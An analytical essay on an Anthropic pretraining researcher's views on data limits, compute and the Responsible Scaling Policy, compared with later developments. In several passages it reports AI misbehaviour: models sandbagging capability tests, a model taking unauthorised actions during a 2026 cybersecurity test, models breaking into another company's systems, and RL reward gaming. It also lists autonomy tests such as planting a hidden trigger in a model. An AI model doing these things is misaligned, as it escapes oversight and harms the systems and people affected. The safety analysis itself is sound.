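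Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* estimates the stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens and projects that developers will use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continue. How close a lab is to that limit depends on the size of its models. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 18 trillion tokens and produces a model with 900 billion parameters. A lab can greatly reduce the compute needed to serve customers by training a smaller model on more text. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the same training compute takes 167 trillion tokens, more than half the stock.

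Repeating text is an obvious response to a shortage of new training data, and Joseph helped study its dangers. He co-wrote *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), led by Danny Hernandez. The team repeated 0.1% of the training data 100 times, so that it made up a tenth of the training text, while the other nine tenths were new. A model with 800 million parameters then did only as well as one half its size, apparently because memorising the repeated part used much of its capacity. This was an extreme test, but *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, repeated whole datasets and found that up to four passes were almost as good as new text.

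A newer approach is to have a model rewrite existing documents. Datology AI, a company that curates training data, reports that its rephrased text, BeyondWeb, substantially outperforms the best public pretraining datasets. Datology has a commercial interest in that result, but Patel and Han's finding on the value of better data is consistent with it. Joseph saw synthetic data as useful for distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, but he also saw a risk that models would reinforce their own errors. Careful rephrasing reduces that risk because a person wrote the original, but it adds little that wasn't already there.

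### Pretraining's share of the compute

Joseph estimated that pretraining took 99% of the compute, which left 1% for everything afterwards. RL could grow tenfold from there and pretraining would still have about 91%. After a hundredfold increase, the two would be about equal.

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that every developer was still spending little on RL, and that raising that spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He expected it to reach hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. That July, xAI presented Grok 4 as having used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Anthropic has not published how it divides compute between the two, so outsiders cannot update Joseph's figure.

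RL also puts more strain on the chips that serve customers, because the model has to generate many attempts to learn from. In May 2025, Sholto Douglas, who works on RL at Anthropic, appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where one topic was whether a shortage of compute for running models would hold back AGI.

### Revenue and the size of training runs

In 2025 Joseph said that a better model makes a more useful product, which brings in revenue to buy compute for an even better model. He mentioned an estimate that GPT-3 cost $5 million to train, which was a lot for a person but manageable for a company.

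The sums are now far larger. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) puts the infrastructure that the largest labs are planning at tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their current profits. The loop Joseph described still holds, but revenue can't pay for the next round of infrastructure by itself, so the loop now depends on investors and lenders advancing money against revenue they expect later. Epoch AI concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

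More money for compute doesn't necessarily mean bigger training runs. Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the 2026 Claude models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and he attributed much of their improvement to better algorithms. About 32,000 of the chips in the example above could do 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 40% MFU.

This favours Joseph's 2024 list, in which he counted algorithms under people. It counts against his description of compute as the main driver, at least if that means the raw size of the final run. It doesn't refute his 2025 remark about chips, because a lab can train modest models and still run short. Researchers need chips to find and test better algorithms, and labs also need them for RL and to serve customers. Epoch AI has estimated that most of the compute OpenAI used in 2024 went into research and experiments, and only a small part into the final training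 of models it released. A lab short of chips also has a reason to keep its models small, so the shortage may explain some of the runs under 10²⁶ operations.

McCandlish's figure covers most of the year's models, but a few others could have been much larger. If the strongest Claude models are among those exceptions, raw compute mattered more at the frontier than the disclosure suggests.

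## How training is tied to safety evaluation

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a public promise not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe until it had suitable precautions. For Joseph's team, this meant a safety test could stop a training run partway through.

Anthropic groups the precautions into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. When Joseph spoke to 80,000 Hours in May 2024, Claude was at ASL-2, which he compared to standard industry practice. ASL-3 would require security good enough to stop most attackers other than governments from stealing the model's weights (its parameters). Before customers could use the model, experts would also have to try hard to get dangerous help from it and fail.

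### Red lines and yellow lines

A red-line capability is one that no model should have until the next level of precautions is ready. Joseph's examples included a model that makes it as easy for a non-expert as for an expert to build a weapon that can kill many people, and a model that helps with a very large cyberattack. Autonomy was harder to define, so Anthropic looked for precursors to it.

Anthropic used yellow lines, tests that were easier to pass than tests for the red-line capabilities. By the time a model passed a red-line test, it would already be dangerous and someone could steal it. A model that passed a yellow-line test might still be harmless, but unless the next level's precautions were ready, Anthropic had to pause training and find out whether the model was close to a red line. If the test was too easy, staff could ask the board to approve a better one. If the model was close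 to a red line, training had to wait for the precautions.

Wiblin put two figures to Joseph, and both match the original policy. Anthropic (2023) promised to run the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (which counts better algorithms as extra compute), and it aimed for a sixfold buffer between the yellow line and the red line. If a model is tested just before it reaches the yellow line, it will have almost four times that line's effective compute by the next test, and a further increase of about 1.5-fold would take it to the red line. With the scaling exponent of 0.05, the full sixfold increase lowers loss by about 9%, and the final 1.5-fold increase lowers it by about 2%.

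Anthropic also promised tests every three months, because better fine-tuning and tools can make an existing model more capable.

### Testing Claude 3 during training

Claude 3 was the first model to go through the whole process. For biological weapons, Anthropic started with multiple-choice questions, reasoning that a model not much better at these probably couldn't help very much. It also ran trials to see whether people did significantly better at relevant tasks with Claude than with a search engine. The autonomy tests included adding a security hole to a popular open-source program, planting a hidden trigger in another language model, and writing a worm that could spread to undefended machines.

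A model reached the yellow line for autonomy if it succeeded at half of the tasks overall. Joseph called this threshold conservative, because a model would have to be far more reliable to complete a series of such tasks while people tried to stop it. But he also said it is often easier to train a model from 10% success to 70% than from 0% to 10%, so a model that fails most of the time may not be far from succeeding. The original policy allowed for this by counting anything a model could do after further training, if that training cost less than 1% of the total training cost.

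The testers used a version of Claude without safety training because they wanted to know what the model was capable of, and because someone who stole the model could remove that training.

Joseph's plans for the training run depended on the results of safety evaluations. Anthropic needed those results partway through the run, and he didn't want to stop it just because the tests weren't ready. Part of him found the exercise of running them "kind of silly", since Claude 3 was only slightly better than GPT-4, which had been out for a long time without causing a catastrophe. But he still wanted the practice while mistakes would do little harm.

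A model tested in the middle of a training run tends to look worse than a finished model trained with the same compute. This effect misled Kaplan's team in 2020. To account for it, Anthropic promised to fine-tune half-trained models before testing them, and relied on the buffer to cover the remaining uncertainty.

### Precautions that arrive with the danger

Joseph liked the RSP partly because people who disagree about the risks can accept the same rule. Someone who expects dangerous models in two years and someone who never expects them can agree on what a company should do if a test shows that a model is dangerous. If the danger takes ten years to arrive, the company won't have spent eight of those years on expensive precautions it didn't need.

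Joseph also liked the incentives. Once a model reached ASL-3, Anthropic couldn't earn anything from it until the safety teams had succeeded, so those teams were under the same pressure as the product teams. Someone from a safety team asked him every week when ASL-3 would arrive, because their deadline depended on when a model reached that level of capability and had no fixed date.

The same pressure gives a company a reason to go easy on its own tests, and outsiders would struggle to notice. Joseph's biggest worry about the policy was under-elicitation, which means failing to bring out everything a model can do. He quoted the saying "No negative result is final", since a better researcher might succeed where the last one failed. He wanted Anthropic's best capabilities researchers to work on the tests. He would also have felt more comfortable with outside auditors, but in 2024 he saw none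 that everyone trusted. Future models might also hide their abilities on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Joseph hoped that weaker models would try this first and get caught.

He also worried about dangers that nobody had thought of or that came sooner than expected. An incident in 2026 partly fits that description. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that Anthropic then paused some training for several weeks. The model had kept treating its environment as a simulation despite evidence that it was connected to the live internet. Anthropic had long expected some kind of rogue behaviour, but the tests that Joseph described measured what a model could do, not what it was inclined to do, which was the problem here.

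### How wide the buffer should be

Mowshowitz thought a sixfold buffer was too small for tests at fourfold intervals. As Wiblin relayed the objection, abilities can appear suddenly and testers can miss them, so a model might pass the red line before anyone knew. Anthropic would then have to consider deleting a model that was very expensive to train, despite strong reasons to keep it.

The arithmetic supports Mowshowitz. If testers miss some of a model's ability, the model gets past the yellow line before the test turns positive, and in the worst case this error multiplies with the interval between tests:

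| Ability the testers miss, in effective compute | Worst case when a test first turns positive | Where that leaves the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 times past the yellow line | Short of the red line by a factor of 1.5 |
| A factor of 1.5 | 6 times past | At the red line |
| A factor of 2 | 8 times past | Beyond the red line by a third |

A factor of two is not much. It corresponds to a difference in loss of about 3.4%, and a new way of prompting or fine-tuning a model could easily have a larger effect.

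Joseph replied that the size of the buffer was a judgement call that Anthropic could revise as it learned more. He said the jump from Claude 2 to Claude 3 was bigger than the gap the policy allowed, so less than a generation's progress could go unchecked, which felt reasonable to him.

This is a good argument for testing during a run, because a model could cross the whole buffer before a single test at the end. It is a weaker argument for a factor of six, because the right factor depends on how far the red line is from the yellow one, which Joseph admitted "we don't really know."

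Joseph said Anthropic would know the buffer was too small if one model stayed below the yellow line and the next went so far past it that the company had to delete it or rush to put the next level's security in place. Wiblin remarked that this was not the ideal way to learn. Joseph agreed that it would be the failure itself and not a warning, but he expected to see smaller overshoots first.

### From fixed numbers to judgement

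Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure five months after the interview. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer confidently. That concedes part of Mowshowitz's point, since it means nobody knew that a sixfold buffer was enough. The October 2024 version also replaced fixed tests with a general duty to show that a model was far enough from the danger. A model that succeeded at the autonomy tasks would now undergo more testing instead of triggering ASL-3.

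That revision kept the fourfold trigger, which was poorly suited to the gains that later came from reinforcement learning (RL). Anthropic tracked effective compute with measures such as loss, which doesn't capture those gains. A model that improved through RL might never set off the trigger, so the regular tests would have to catch it. Anthropic lengthened the interval between those tests from three months to six, a month after OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model. Anthropic said that frequent testing left its teams too little time to test thoroughly.

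Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 precautions in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed a red line, but it could no longer rule this out. Joseph had imagined that a positive result on a yellow-line test would leave time for a closer look. In practice, the closer look was inconclusive, and Anthropic applied the precautions to be safe.

This still supported his argument about incentives, because the precautions were ready when the model was. But eight days earlier, Anthropic had removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that a few employees who could steal a model added little to the risk, which came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded one.

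The biggest change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures alone, because if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. Joseph had made much the same argument against a general pause in 2024, saying that only the companies that cared most would stop, but he had not applied it to Anthropic's own promises. When Wiblin asked what would happen if the company couldn't secure a dangerous model, he said "we should pause" and put all efforts into safety and security.

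Under the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay models that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, but only if it is clearly ahead or all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. In a close race with a careless rival, Anthropic has promised only to explain its decision. If the explanation relies heavily on what other companies are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, must approve it. Anthropic now also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. This schedule depends on the calendar and model releases, so it no longer ties tests to particular points in a training run.

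Joseph had called the clause on competitors a last resort. In the 2023 text, it covered an emergency in which someone like a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic would have consulted governments before using it. A footnote added that even if other companies had dangerous models, it would not be acceptable for Anthropic to have them too. Under version 3.0, competitors' behaviour is an ordinary part of the decision.

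Joseph also couldn't imagine anyone at Anthropic skipping the RSP because there was money to be made. Nobody had to, because Anthropic rewrote the policy in public and through its board, following the procedure he had described. He was right that the company would follow its own process, but that process was a weaker safeguard for the commitment than he suggested.

### The delayed training run

In November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, RL and inference (running the models) to work such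 as alignment.

This resembles, on a small scale, what Joseph said Anthropic should do, but no yellow-line test triggered it. Amodei decided that the next model needed a higher standard than the company had reached. A rule based on tests would have let training begin and stopped it later. Because the decision was discretionary, Anthropic could act sooner, but it could also have done nothing.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay set Anthropic back. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and been due to spend the six weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would probably produce a whistleblower. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland called Amodei's essay a step in the right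 direction that didn't go far enough.

### Alignment during pretraining or after it

Delaying pretraining is a slightly odd way to improve alignment, because Anthropic gives Claude much of its character after pretraining. In 2024 Joseph said that people can "fine-tune away any of the safety training". For that reason, the original RSP treated safety training as almost irrelevant to a model's safety level. Most of a model's dangerous knowledge comes from pretraining, and post-training only makes the model less likely to reveal it.

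Developers can get around this during pretraining by leaving dangerous text out of the training data, so that a thief has less dangerous knowledge to unlock. But a mistake in pretraining can take months to correct, while a team can repeat post-training many times on the same pretrained model. So it makes sense to do most alignment work in post-training and use pretraining for things that later training can't reliably add or remove.

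According to Nolan, Anthropic and OpenAI both traced their models' misbehaviour in the 2026 incidents partly to RL, a later stage of training in which a model can learn to get a high score in ways its developers didn't intend. A six-week delay gives Anthropic time to fix these faults before it has a stronger model to train. The delay helps security more directly, because the weights need protection starting on the first day of pretraining.

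### The case for working on capabilities

Joseph defends his job by arguing that safety researchers need frontier models and that other companies would not slow down if Anthropic vanished.

The incidents of 2026 support the first claim because they involved skills that 2024 models didn't have. Joseph's favourite example of safety progress, interpretability (the study of models' inner workings), is more ambiguous because much of that work didn't need a frontier model. Anthropic's interpretability team began with tiny single-layer models and took years to reach the ones that customers use.

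On the second claim, there is now evidence that rivals will slow down in some circumstances. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). None of this shows that OpenAI would relax if a competitor disappeared, so Joseph's guess still looks right.

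It doesn't fully answer Mowshowitz's objection about lost time. Wiblin suggested that Mowshowitz would want more coordination to regain some of it. Joseph answered that people can only control what they do themselves and must take the rest of the world roughly as it is. That is reasonable advice for one engineer, but if researchers at every leading company follow it, they can all end up going faster than most of them want.

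Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. On leaving, Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are locked in a race because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. Coxon urged researchers to call for different conditions rather than put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". Joseph had taken comfort from the safety team's willingness to help with Claude 3 Opus, which suggested to him that he was "maybe not doing evil". Their agreement was weak evidence because they had all chosen to work at Anthropic, as Coxon had before deciding to leave.

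A comment on StanislavKrym's post puts rough numbers on the case for staying in the race. In its example, things go well with a probability of 80% if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI quickly and 60% if a competitor does, so stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome. A coordinated slowdown would raise the probability to 90%, but if Anthropic had to leave the race to bring one about, it would need at least a two-in-three chance of succeeding to justify leaving. It would give up much less if it could campaign for a slowdown while it kept training.

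Amodei has chosen the second course. He wrote in September that companies must improve their models more slowly, and in November that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, probably with China's agreement.

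Joseph's case is strongest if researchers with the best models can solve alignment in the next few years. If solving it will take much longer, safety researchers gain more from extra time than from a better model. Coxon thinks agreements between American companies have become more viable, but is less confident about preventing a global race, which might require a temporary ban on improving capabilities.
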